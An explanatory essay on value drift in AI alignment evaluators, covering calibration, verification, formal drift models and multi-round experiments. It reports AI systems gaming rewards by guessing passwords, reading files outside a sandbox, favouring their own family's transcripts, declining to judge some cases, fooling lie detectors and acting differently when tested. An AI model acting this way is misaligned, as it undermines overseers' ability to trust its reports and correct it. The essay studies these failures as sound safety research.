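# Value Drift in Automated Alignment Evaluators: Verification and Calibration

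## Automated alignment evaluators and the ways they can drift

An automated alignment evaluator is an AI system that judges whether another AI system, the *evaluated model*, behaves as people intend. It reads what the evaluated model wrote or did and returns a score, a ranking or a flag. Developers use these results to compare models, choose training data and help decide whether a model is fit for release. The evaluator applies written criteria, called its *rubric*, which may penalize lying to the user, helping with a crime, or trying to switch off a monitor.

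Developers give this work to AI mainly because there is too much of it for people to do. *Petri* (2025), Anthropic's post introducing the open-source auditing tool of that name, explains that without an automated judge, the company's researchers would have to read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, often tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes about 4,100 audit sessions per model and tens of thousands of test transcripts in all, of which human experts read hundreds.

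An evaluator is a model that its makers revise, retrain and replace. A replacement can apply the same rubric differently. If the old evaluator helped shape or select the new one, each version may differ from the last in the same direction, and the evaluator's own scores may not show it.

### From rubric to decision

Petri is a convenient example because its parts are public. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a scenario. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, tests for sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement) towards a user in a manic episode. An auditor model invents the user, writes the evaluated model's standing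 instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with it, rewinding to try another approach when the model resists.

A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy, and justifies each score by citing particular messages. In Anthropic's first released design, the judge extracts quotations and key moments before writing a summary from them, which made it less likely to invent details. The average scores are used to compare models, and the people who decide on further training and release see that comparison. If a transcript scores 8 for sycophancy, a researcher sorting by score will find it near the top, read the cited messages and decide whether the fault is real. If the judge gives it a 2 instead, quite possibly nobody will open the transcript, which makes undue leniency harder to notice than undue severity.

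Petri's judge is a *prompted judge*, a general-purpose language model that receives the rubric and the transcript as text. Its developers can change it by editing the prompt, without any training. A *reward model* is a network trained to score responses, usually on pairs in which a person or an AI marked the better one. Developers then use the scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts another model towards outputs that score well. Most of a reward model's rubric is implicit in its training labels. An *auditing agent*, such as Petri's auditor, gathers evidence by setting up situations, simulating tools and choosing what to ask next. All three count as evaluators because a change in any of them can change the verdict. Early versions of Petri's auditor sometimes gave up after one refusal and sometimes pressured the model into misbehaving. Either habit would change the scores even if the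 judge stayed the same.

### How an evaluator can shape its own replacement

An evaluator labels the outputs of a model in training. Developers use the labels to reward some behaviour, discard some data or choose between versions of the model. The finished model is more capable than the one before it, so developers use it, or a closely related model, to evaluate the next one. A *successor* is a later version that an earlier one helped to produce or select. Through this loop, whatever an evaluator favours can pass to its successor.

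Anthropic's 2026 assessment contains a good part of the loop. Claude Mythos 5 investigated and judged its successor, Mythos 5.1, with a variant of Mythos 5 as a second investigator. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated episodes from the successor's training for cheating and for signs that it was thinking about how a grader would mark it. Mythos 5, which had scored the audit, also read a near-final draft of the assessment, with access to internal discussions, and found it accurate and "unusually candid". Anthropic presents the Opus 4.8 ratings as monitoring, so they are not evidence that an evaluator's labels were used directly as reward. Still, models from one family filled several roles in which a shared preference could go unnoticed.

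### Four things that can change

*Evaluator drift* is any change over time in how well an evaluator's judgments match the intended standard. Nobody can observe that standard directly, so developers use *reference judgments*, usually people's labels, which the evaluator is supposed to reproduce. How well the evaluator's judgments match the reference judgments can shift when there is a change in the evaluator's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its rubric, the cases it judges, or the reference judgments themselves.

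Many evaluators run on commercial services, where a model's weights can change without an announcement. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a version update or a silent change to the provider's prompt can alter how a judge scores. An alarm could then mean either that the evaluated system got worse or that the judge got stricter. Changes between generations can also be small and specific. Anthropic tests its models for *self-preference*, an evaluator's tendency to favour outputs from itself, its family or AI systems in general. It has each model grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it in one condition that Claude wrote them and in the other that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient towards supposed Claude transcripts. The gap was tiny, but no Claude model since Opus 4.7 had shown a clear one, so a developer who assumed the problem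 had gone would have been wrong.

Rubric changes are often deliberate. For the same assessment, Anthropic added measures of motivated reasoning and sandbox escape (breaking out of an isolated test computer). Other changes are harder to notice. According to *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), rubric edits that preserve a judge's agreement on a benchmark can still shift its preferences in a chosen direction on other material, and models trained on the judge's labels inherit the shift.

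An evaluator's performance can also change because the cases it judges change. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations harder to recognise as tests, so an evaluator that did well on the old scenarios may do worse on the new ones even if it hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" for this loss of agreement by a fixed judge as the stream of cases changes, whereas *Who Drifted* uses the phrase for a change in the judge. Evaluators also affect which cases count by refusing some of them. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two judge models were asked to rate the auditor's conduct in the same 893 transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined 126 of them, mostly on weapons and cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Swapping one judge for the other would therefore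 change which transcripts are included in the average, and the missing ones would not be a random sample.

Finally, the human judgments used as a reference can shift, either because raters change their minds or because the raters themselves are replaced. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), human raters scored an unchanged research idea 0.44 points higher in a second wave than in the first, so an evaluator fitted to the first wave and left unchanged would have seemed harsh by the second. It also matters whose judgments serve as the reference. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared an AI evaluator with two annotators from different cultural backgrounds on 40 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.35 with the other.

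An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of cases with settled labels. Developers keep it out of training and tuning, and have each new evaluator score it. If the rubric is also fixed, any change in the scores beyond sampling noise must come from the evaluator. Without such a fixed reference, developers can't separate changes in the evaluator from other changes. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* about systems that revise their own evaluation criteria, where a higher score may mean only that the criteria now measure something else.

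### What sets value drift apart

*Value drift* is evaluator drift that changes which behaviour the evaluator favours, rather than only making it noisier or stricter across the board. Several ordinary defects superficially resemble it, and Anthropic's 2025 comparison of five judge models has examples of most of them.

Random error is the most familiar kind of evaluator error. When Anthropic had a judge score the same transcript twice, the two scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85, so any single score contains a fair amount of noise. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to uniformly lenient, rating transcripts as less misaligned than the other judges did. Moving its threshold would not have fully corrected this, because it also tended to answer either 1 or 10. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) lower misalignment scores than other judges did, but its scores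 for other models were close to theirs. Anthropic called this a potential bias and the evidence for it slight. If real, the bias favors models from GPT-5's own developer, but one measurement cannot show drift, because GPT-5 may have had the bias since its release. It would be evidence of value drift only if an earlier version lacked it.

The evaluated model may also learn to exploit an evaluator that has not drifted. During the training of Mythos 5.1, some computer tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and the set-up rewarded runs in which it guessed common ones. The tasks had this flaw from the start, and training exposed it. Scores that rise in this way can look like progress, and an anchor set would show no change in the evaluator. Exploitation can later cause drift if the exploiting model's outputs are used to train the next evaluator.

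### Two evaluators that agree with people equally often

The simplest measure of an evaluator is *agreement*, the share of cases on which it gives the same verdict as the reference judgments. Agreement can hide a consistent error on one kind of case. Suppose people judge 100 replies and find 80 acceptable and 20 in violation, and 10 of the violations are harmful flattery. Evaluator A errs on 10 replies at random, while evaluator B errs only by accepting the harmful flattery. Both have 90% agreement, even though B misses every case of harmful flattery.

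| | People: violation | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| A passes | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| B flags | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B passes | 10 | 80 | 90 |

Both agree with people on 90 cases. Some of that agreement is cheap, because an evaluator that passes nearly everything will often be right when most replies are acceptable. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

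Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the evaluator and the people each flagged at their own rate but independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For A, $p_e$ = (0.26 × 0.20) + (0.74 × 0.80) = 0.644, so kappa is 0.256 / 0.356, about 0.72. For B, $p_e$ = (0.10 × 0.20) + (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.74, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.26, about 0.62.

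*Sensitivity* is the share of true violations that an evaluator flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable cases that it passes. Evaluator A scores 90% on both. Evaluator B has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of 50%, which strongly suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show what. Counting by type of violation shows that the problem is flattery, since B catches all 10 violations that don't involve it and none of the 10 that do.

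Even kappa, sensitivity and specificity together can fail to reveal a systematic bias. Suppose that only 2 of the 20 violations had involved flattery, and that a third evaluator's only errors were passing both of those and flagging 8 acceptable replies for being blunt. Its table would match A's in every cell, so every statistic computed from it would match too, even though all its errors favour flattery.

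The difference matters once the verdicts are used in training. Of the 74 replies that A passes, 2 are violations, of no particular kind. Of the 90 that B passes, 10 are violations and all of them are flattery, so a model trained on them is consistently taught to flatter. Whether this effect builds up over many rounds of training is disputed. If A was last year's evaluator and B is its replacement, the change is value drift, but a developer who tracks only agreement would miss it because agreement stayed at 90%.

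### Calibration and verification

*Calibration* means measuring an evaluator's errors against reference judgments and adjusting the evaluator or correcting its results. Anthropic advises Petri users to check the judge against a small set of manually reviewed transcripts before running it at scale. Reviewers will not agree perfectly either, so Kleinkop and colleagues want a judge's agreement compared with the agreement among annotators. Calibrating evaluator B would reveal its 50% sensitivity, and the developer could raise the estimated number of violations to match, but would still not know which of the 90 passed replies were violations.

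*Verification* means gathering evidence, independent of the evaluator's own scores, that it still applies the intended standard. Planted faults and outside testers can both provide this evidence. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials, and a follow-up search showed that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators had caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations had missed. This is stronger evidence of limited coverage than of bad values in the evaluator, but rereading the internal scores would not have revealed the problem.

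A well-calibrated evaluator may still have poor values. Kleinkop and colleagues specify that "human alignment" in their work means agreement with people on a particular task, not the alignment of the judge model itself. An evaluator can match the labels because it applies the standard behind them, or because it has learned to predict what labellers say about familiar kinds of cases. The calibration sample cannot show which explanation is correct, and the two kinds of evaluator can reach different judgements on cases unlike those in the sample.

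Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives the gap a simple mathematical form. Each simulated belief has an alignment signal, meaning how well it does on a test, and a true value, meaning what it does in the world. If both follow a normal distribution around zero with correlation $\rho$, the share of beliefs that do well on the test and harm in the world is

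$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, which would be a very good test by most standards, this is still about 10%. Eicher then let populations of models reproduce according to their test scores. The final scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 regardless of the test's quality, while the average true value ranged from roughly zero with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one. These beliefs are pairs of random numbers, so the simulation doesn't show how large the gap between score and true value is in any real system. But an evaluator that developers pick for its agreement with labels has been through the same kind of selection, so its agreement score likewise doesn't reveal its true value.

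## Theoretical arguments for and against drift over many iterations

The gap between what an evaluator rewards and what its developers intend may grow, shrink or stay the same as one version replaces another. The outcome depends on how each version's errors relate to those of the next, and on whether anything outside the loop corrects them.

### How small changes compound

Suppose an evaluator either flags or passes each case in a fixed set, and each successor reverses 2% of its predecessor's verdicts, picked independently at random. Let $a_n$ be the share of cases on which generation $n$ agrees with the first evaluator. A case counts towards the next generation's agreement if the verdict matched and the successor left it alone, or if it differed and the successor happened to reverse it back:

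$$a_{n+1} = 0.98\,a_n + 0.02\,(1 - a_n)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $a_{n+1} - \tfrac12 = 0.96\,(a_n - \tfrac12)$. Since the first evaluator agrees with itself completely,

$$a_n = \frac{1 + 0.96^n}{2}$$

Agreement with the first evaluator is about 83% after 10 generations and 65% after 30. It tends towards 50%, where the latest evaluator's verdict carries no information about the first evaluator's. A developer who compares each evaluator only with the one before it sees 98% agreement every time.

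If the first evaluator flagged 20 replies in 100, random reversals would noticeably raise the flag rate. The tenth successor would flag about 30, because there are more passes than flags to reverse. Changes in a single direction are harder to notice. Suppose each successor passes 2% of the violations its predecessor caught and changes nothing else. Neighbouring versions then agree on at least 99.6% of cases, and after 30 generations the latest still agrees with the first on about 91%. But it catches only 55% of the violations the first one caught ($0.98^{30}$). If the violations it misses are mostly of one kind, such as flattery, this is value drift.

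The same 2% disagreement can also be harmless. Suppose that 90% of cases are clear and their verdicts never change, while each successor reverses a fifth of its predecessor's verdicts on the borderline 10%. Successive evaluators agree 98% of the time, but agreement with the first evaluator never falls below 95%, because the same few cases flip back and forth. Errors also do not accumulate if developers train every evaluator afresh on the same reliable labels, because none of them learns from its predecessor's verdicts.

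Partial correction can greatly reduce drift. If reviewers find and repair a fifth of the accumulated disagreements in each generation, agreement under the random model settles at about 93% instead of sinking towards 50%. This only works for errors that the reviewers can recognise. For other errors, the repair rate is zero and the original calculation applies.

Comparing each version with the first one can reveal drift, but only if the test can detect what has been lost. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving systems, uses this approach by measuring drift from the initial model. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a sequence of programs in which the test misses the loss. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast at one task but unable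 to solve another. After five updates, it scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. The score rises with every update, so comparing the last program with the first under the same time limit also shows progress. A single test with a longer limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time.

### Training searches for an evaluator's mistakes

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because training and selection favour whatever scores well, including whatever an evaluator overrates. Gao and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, they used a "gold-standard" reward model to supply the labels. They trained other reward models on those labels, then optimised language models against these imperfect copies. As optimisation continued,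 the gold score rose and then fell, even though the imperfect reward models had not changed.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the curve is back at zero when $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. So a developer who optimises about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point has, by the gold standard, gained nothing at all.

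*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so removing the explicit evaluator doesn't prevent overoptimization. More labels should delay the decline, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size.

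All this happens with a fixed evaluator, so it is exploitation and not yet evaluator drift. It matters here because it pushes errors in a particular direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated prompt optimiser working from a test case with an inverted label. The agent had correctly flagged missing tax clauses, but the label marked this as a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt. The loop turned a labelling error that would otherwise have produced one wrong number into a change in the next version's behaviour.

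### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025), a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the most general case for drift. Its *Alignment Drift Hypothesis* is that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for alignment using fixed and unreliable measures.

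The first argument is an analogy with thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, and random molecular motion spreads its heat until the pot and the room are equally warm. A model aligned to a specification is also in an unusual state, so random changes to its weights or memory will more often lead away from alignment than towards it. Developers can counter this by selecting for alignment, just as a burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out, but a fixed measure of alignment becomes less useful as models change in ways it doesn't detect. Clymer and colleagues concede that the similarity between limited fuel and limited selection is probably a coincidence. Experience with reward models supports the second half of the analogy, because they stop being useful if developers optimise against them for too long.

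They illustrate the idea with an imaginary agent whose long-term memory keeps changing its attitudes. Developers adjust its training until their lie detectors stop firing, but the detectors fire again as the memory grows. Each correction removes only the agents whose misalignment is visible, so undetected misalignment becomes more common with every round.

Clymer and colleagues then raise an objection to their own argument. Visible misalignment gets corrected, so a model has to drift into misalignment that stays hidden while it still performs well. That state is very specific, as alignment is, so they ask why a model should drift from alignment to hidden misalignment and not back.

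Their possible answer is a *counting argument*, which needs three claims about the space of all settings of a model's weights:

1. The regions of covert misalignment are, in total, far larger than the regions of alignment.
2. Paths along which performance stays good connect the two kinds of region.
3. After long training, other things being equal, a model is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

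If the first claim is false, there is no reason to expect random movement to favour misalignment. If the second is false, a model that starts to leave the aligned region performs worse, and training pushes it back. If the third is false, the starting point could matter more than the size of the regions. Clymer and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested any of these claims.

The claims concern catastrophically misaligned models, but less severe misalignment would still count as drift in an evaluator. Many different evaluators fit the same finite set of labels, so the first claim is more plausible for evaluators, though the resulting drift could be correspondingly small.

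The three concluded from the evidence available in late 2025 that the hypothesis was probably false for current language-model agents. Some findings supported parts of it. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training, and training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers had not trained it to be harmless or honest, still reasoned in a mostly benign way. Most known misalignment also looked like a persona from the pre-training data or a habit that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than a goal that a model had acquired by chance.

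Their own experiment was inconclusive. They trained LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct on a neutral instruction-following dataset and then tested it on email scenarios in which obeying the law conflicted with preserving itself, but its behavior barely changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict and they could not explain. Newer evidence is less reassuring about drift without selection. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that aligned models from two families became misaligned after repeated training that began from their own safe outputs.

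### Two toy models of drift

Even if the hypothesis is true, drift might be too slow to matter. To study its speed, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has a fixed probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and its misalignment is either always or never detectable. At each step, some aligned agents become misaligned, and developers replace the misaligned agents they can detect with new aligned ones. The new agents copy both traits from values already in the population.

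The aligned share falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it drops about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The decline slows because agents that drift quickly tend to be caught and removed. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents are ones that take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, most take more than 20. The expected time to drift therefore grows linearly with the number of steps elapsed, which makes the decline roughly logarithmic.

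The amount of damage depends on the starting population. In the first simulation, many agents had drift probabilities near zero, so stable ones were soon selected. With fewer such agents, more of the population became undetectably misaligned before the rate levelled off. The model assumes that detection never improves and misaligned agents never recover, so the number of undetectably misaligned agents can only grow. But it also assumes that every replacement starts out aligned, which limits the damage. Developers who use a drifted evaluator to choose its successor have no guaranteed supply of aligned replacements.

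The second toy model follows a single system through gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments by which developers train neural networks. It has four adjustable parameters, namely capability $C$, alignment $A$, detector bias $B$ and detector variance. Training minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\bigl[\,C + \min\bigl(1,\ (A + B)\,z\bigr) - N\,\bigr]$$

The middle term is the detector's reading. The random factor $z$ averages 1 and varies more when the detector variance is higher. $N$ is usually zero but occasionally a small penalty proportional to $A$, which moves the system away from alignment.

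With a noiseless detector ($z = 1$), the equations imply that training reverses only half of each drop in alignment. If $A = 1$ and $B = 0$ at the start, a nudge that lowers alignment by 0.02 reduces the reading to 0.98. Training then raises the reading, but because the reading depends only on the sum of $A$ and $B$, each adjustment raises both equally. The reading returns to 1 when each has risen by 0.01. Alignment is then 0.99, the detector overstates it by 0.01, and training makes no further correction. After fifty such nudges and corrections, alignment has fallen to 0.5, but the reading is still 1.

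Noise adds to the problem because a noisy detector sometimes gives a perfectly aligned system a low reading. Training responds in part by raising the bias, which creates slack that later nudges use up without lowering the reading.

When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero, and with a large enough penalty the system stayed aligned. Such a penalty could exist in practice. If a lie detector reads internal representations that a model also needs for writing code, distorting them to fool the detector would make the code worse. Nobody knows how large this penalty is in real systems.

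The result depends heavily on the detector's bias being one of the parameters that training can change. This is reasonable for a probe that reads the trained model's own activations or for a model that grades itself, but less so for a separate judge with frozen weights, because training the evaluated model can't alter the judge. The evaluated model can still learn to write what that judge overrates, but this exploits the judge's existing error without enlarging it. The even split is also an assumption. If fooling the detector is harder than restoring alignment, training repairs more of each nudge.

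### Selection by an imperfect test

Both toy models keep the detection method fixed or let it decay. In Eicher's simulation, models reproduce according to a test that only partly tracks their true value, and the test can also improve. Each model has a set of beliefs, and each question activates some of them. A model's score $F$ is the average alignment signal of its activated beliefs, weighted by activation strength, and is calculated without using true value. The model's chance of reproducing is proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of selection.

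In the simplest version, raising $\beta$ changed how quickly the population settled but had little effect on where it settled. The average true value ended between 0.17 and 0.23 at every setting. Offspring were exact copies of their parents, so stronger selection could only spread beliefs that were already present. Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters (benign, neutral and deceptive) and let random mutations bring in new ones. Mutation gave selection more variation to act on, and under the strongest selection it raised the final test score from about 0.70 to 0.96. The true value was slightly negative throughout, falling from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection.

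Without mutation, a population that drew 10% of its beliefs from the deceptive cluster ended with 32% deceptive beliefs. This difference overstates the growth, because Eicher counts any belief with a good signal and a negative value as deceptive, whichever cluster it came from. The neutral cluster's average value is barely above zero, so it must have supplied many such beliefs from the start.

The attempted remedies are more informative. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, without any other change, lowered average true value by 0.060. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 0.044. Combining both with mutation raised true value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive share by 0.087. Eicher's conclusion also lists higher test scores as a benefit, but the results show no significant change in them. In this model, then, drift is avoidable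 if the evaluator keeps getting better at recognising true value. However, the simulation takes that improvement as an input, and the main difficulty is finding a way to achieve it.

### What the self-rewarding guarantee covers

In *self-rewarding* training, a model repeatedly scores its own outputs and trains on the scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) proves that this process converges under certain conditions. This suggests that the arguments for drift are not decisive, since they would otherwise make self-rewarding training the worst possible arrangement.

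They define the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the logarithm of the probability that the current model $\pi_t$ gives it, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. The next model maximises this reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the current one. Their theorem concerns $u_T$, the share of prompts on which the final model, after $T$ rounds, is still unsure of its own favourite response, meaning that it gives that response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, $u_T$ is no larger than the sum of two terms:

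$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\cdot\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples per round, and $\kappa_0$ is large when the initial model is unsure of its favourite responses.

The proof needs three assumptions. The best model for each round's objective must lie within the class that training can reach. On every prompt and in every round, the model must give its top-ranked response a probability of at least $c > 0$, and that response must exceed the second-ranked one by a margin of at least $\gamma > 0$.

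Fu and colleagues stress that the second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a poor start soon stops mattering. Their definitions weaken this conclusion somewhat, because the minimum $c$ includes the initial model. This means $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the second term is never larger than the first. An unsure initial model also makes $c$ small, and $c$ stays in the bound however long training runs.

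For evaluator drift, what the process converges to matters more. In the theorem, the "optimal" response is the one to which the model itself assigns the highest probability. If every round reaches its objective exactly, the new probabilities are proportional to the old ones raised to some power greater than 1, which makes likely responses likelier and never changes their order. Suppose a model gives a flattering answer 60% of the time and an honest one 40%, and each round squares the odds. Flattery rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The model becomes very consistent and satisfies the guarantee better each round.

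The theorem therefore doesn't bear on agreement with an outside standard, unless the initial model's most probable answers already meet that standard. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim at an external true preference. Their reward is also a simplification, since many self-rewarding systems prompt the model to judge its answers instead of using the answers' probabilities.

So experiments can still go wrong despite the guarantee. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy eventually collapsed while the self-assigned reward kept rising, and mixing in a small share of prompts with known answers prevented the collapse. Letting the evaluator adapt along with the model is also not enough by itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two can settle into a new and less visible form of reward hacking.

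### Who certifies the evaluator

Relying on an outside standard leads to a circularity objection. An evaluator can certify that a model is aligned only if the evaluator is itself trustworthy. To establish that, somebody must already be able to recognise alignment, and anyone who could do so reliably and at scale would hardly need the evaluator. Using a second evaluator to check the first raises the same question about the second.

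The objection is weaker when the rubric is settled, because people can check a sample of verdicts without being able to do the whole job themselves. Deciding what should count as a violation in a new kind of case is harder to delegate, because there are no established answers to check against.

One reply is that delegation has never required full verification. Scientists rely on results they have not reproduced because others can inspect the procedures, dispute the findings and correct them. Developers could similarly trust an evaluator if it can apply general principles to cases they don't settle, it handles unusual cases predictably, and people can find and fix its mistakes. They could start with a modest evaluator under close supervision and extend its role as evidence accumulates.

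This weakens the objection, because each of these conditions is narrower than alignment and easier to test. But they still need testing, and predictability isn't very useful alone, since an evaluator that passes every flattering reply is predictable. The argument depends mostly on people being able to find the evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator that recognises when people are testing it, and behaves differently then, would fail that condition while appearing to meet it.

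Moser and colleagues show that full verification by machine is impossible, at least in the most general setting. They consider an automatic gate that must always decide whether to accept a proposed update to a program. Ideally it would accept every real improvement and nothing else. But if the program currently fails a task, a proposed update can run the gate on itself, then fail the task if the gate accepts it and succeed if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts an update that doesn't help or rejects a real improvement. Adding randomness or hiding the gate's code makes such an update harder to construct, but one still exists.

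The theorem is a worst-case result about programs that may run for any length of time, and it does not rule out useful gates. A gate that requires a mathematical proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones. If running time and the number of candidates are limited, a gate can test every candidate and always be right about the time-limited score, but this is the same score that rose while the ten-task program got worse. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

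### Formal results on trusting a successor

Older theoretical work concerns whether an agent would want to preserve its goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proved that an agent will not choose to alter its utility function, the formal measure of what it wants, if it judges possible changes by its present one. A successor with different goals would look worse by the current ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) modelled agents that can rewrite either their goals or their way of choosing actions. It found that the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals.

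An agent that wants a faithful successor may be unable to recognise one. It could in principle trust a successor by proving that whatever the successor concludes will be true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that Löb's theorem rules this out when the two share the same axioms. The theorem states that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can already prove the statement. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, or that those of a successor that reasons in the same way are.

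Perfect rationality also turns out to matter a great deal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, compared agents that have slightly wrong goals with agents that make slightly suboptimal choices. Let $\epsilon$ be the size of the error and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, the weight that the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. If an agent has slightly wrong goals but pursues them perfectly, it loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, however long it runs. If its choices are slightly off, the worst-case loss after $t$ steps of possible self-modification is

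$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

which grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. Future losses count for less today, so an error that looks negligible now can allow a change that costs far more later. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first agent never loses more than 2% of the maximum value, while the second could lose everything within 67 steps.

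Applied to evaluators, this suggests that slightly wrong values are less dangerous over many generations than a slightly careless choice of successor. But the result transfers only loosely, because Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case, not the likely one, and assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human operator can correct it. Both assumptions fail when developers choose the next evaluator themselves, using cases the current evaluator did not label.

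## Experiments in which models and evaluators change over successive rounds

Multi-round experiments on evaluators are short, usually two to six rounds. Most measure whether an evaluator picks the correct or more helpful answer, which is not the same as testing its values. They do show where drift can start. An evaluator can fall behind as the models it judges improve, and it can change when the same model both gives the answers and judges them. Its tendencies can also pass to models trained on its output.

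### Newer models, unchanged judges

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well an unchanged evaluator judges answers from newer models. Their judges read a question and two answers and picked the better one. The researchers grouped nine open models by their success rate on olympiad-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. Four weaker models got between 17% and 26% right, and five stronger ones between 42% and 50%. Every test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the better answer was known and a judge could not succeed by recognising a model's style.

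The two groups stand in for older and newer models. The dates fit only roughly (Qwen2.5-7B, in the stronger group, came out a month before Ministral-8B, in the weaker one), so the experiment mainly compares models by strength. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned each of three base models as a judge in three ways. The first trained it to imitate correct judgments written by GPT-4o. The second used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better output in a pair. The third combined the two. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

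All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The three base models, before any training as judges, lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the same switch. The average loss was 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the untrained ones. Much of the decline may therefore come from strong models' mistakes being harder to spot, rather than from the judges' training going out of date.

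A fairer test of staleness keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge's training. On the stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers beat the old judges by an average of 4.1 points, with a range of 0.3 to 7.6. On the weaker models' answers, they did 1.1 points worse than the old judges on average, so the stronger models' answers were not just better training material in general. The table gives the DPO judges' accuracy, in per cent, on questions absent from their training.

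| Judge's training | Llama-3.1-8B: weaker / stronger answers | Ministral-8B: weaker / stronger answers | Mistral-24B: weaker / stronger answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
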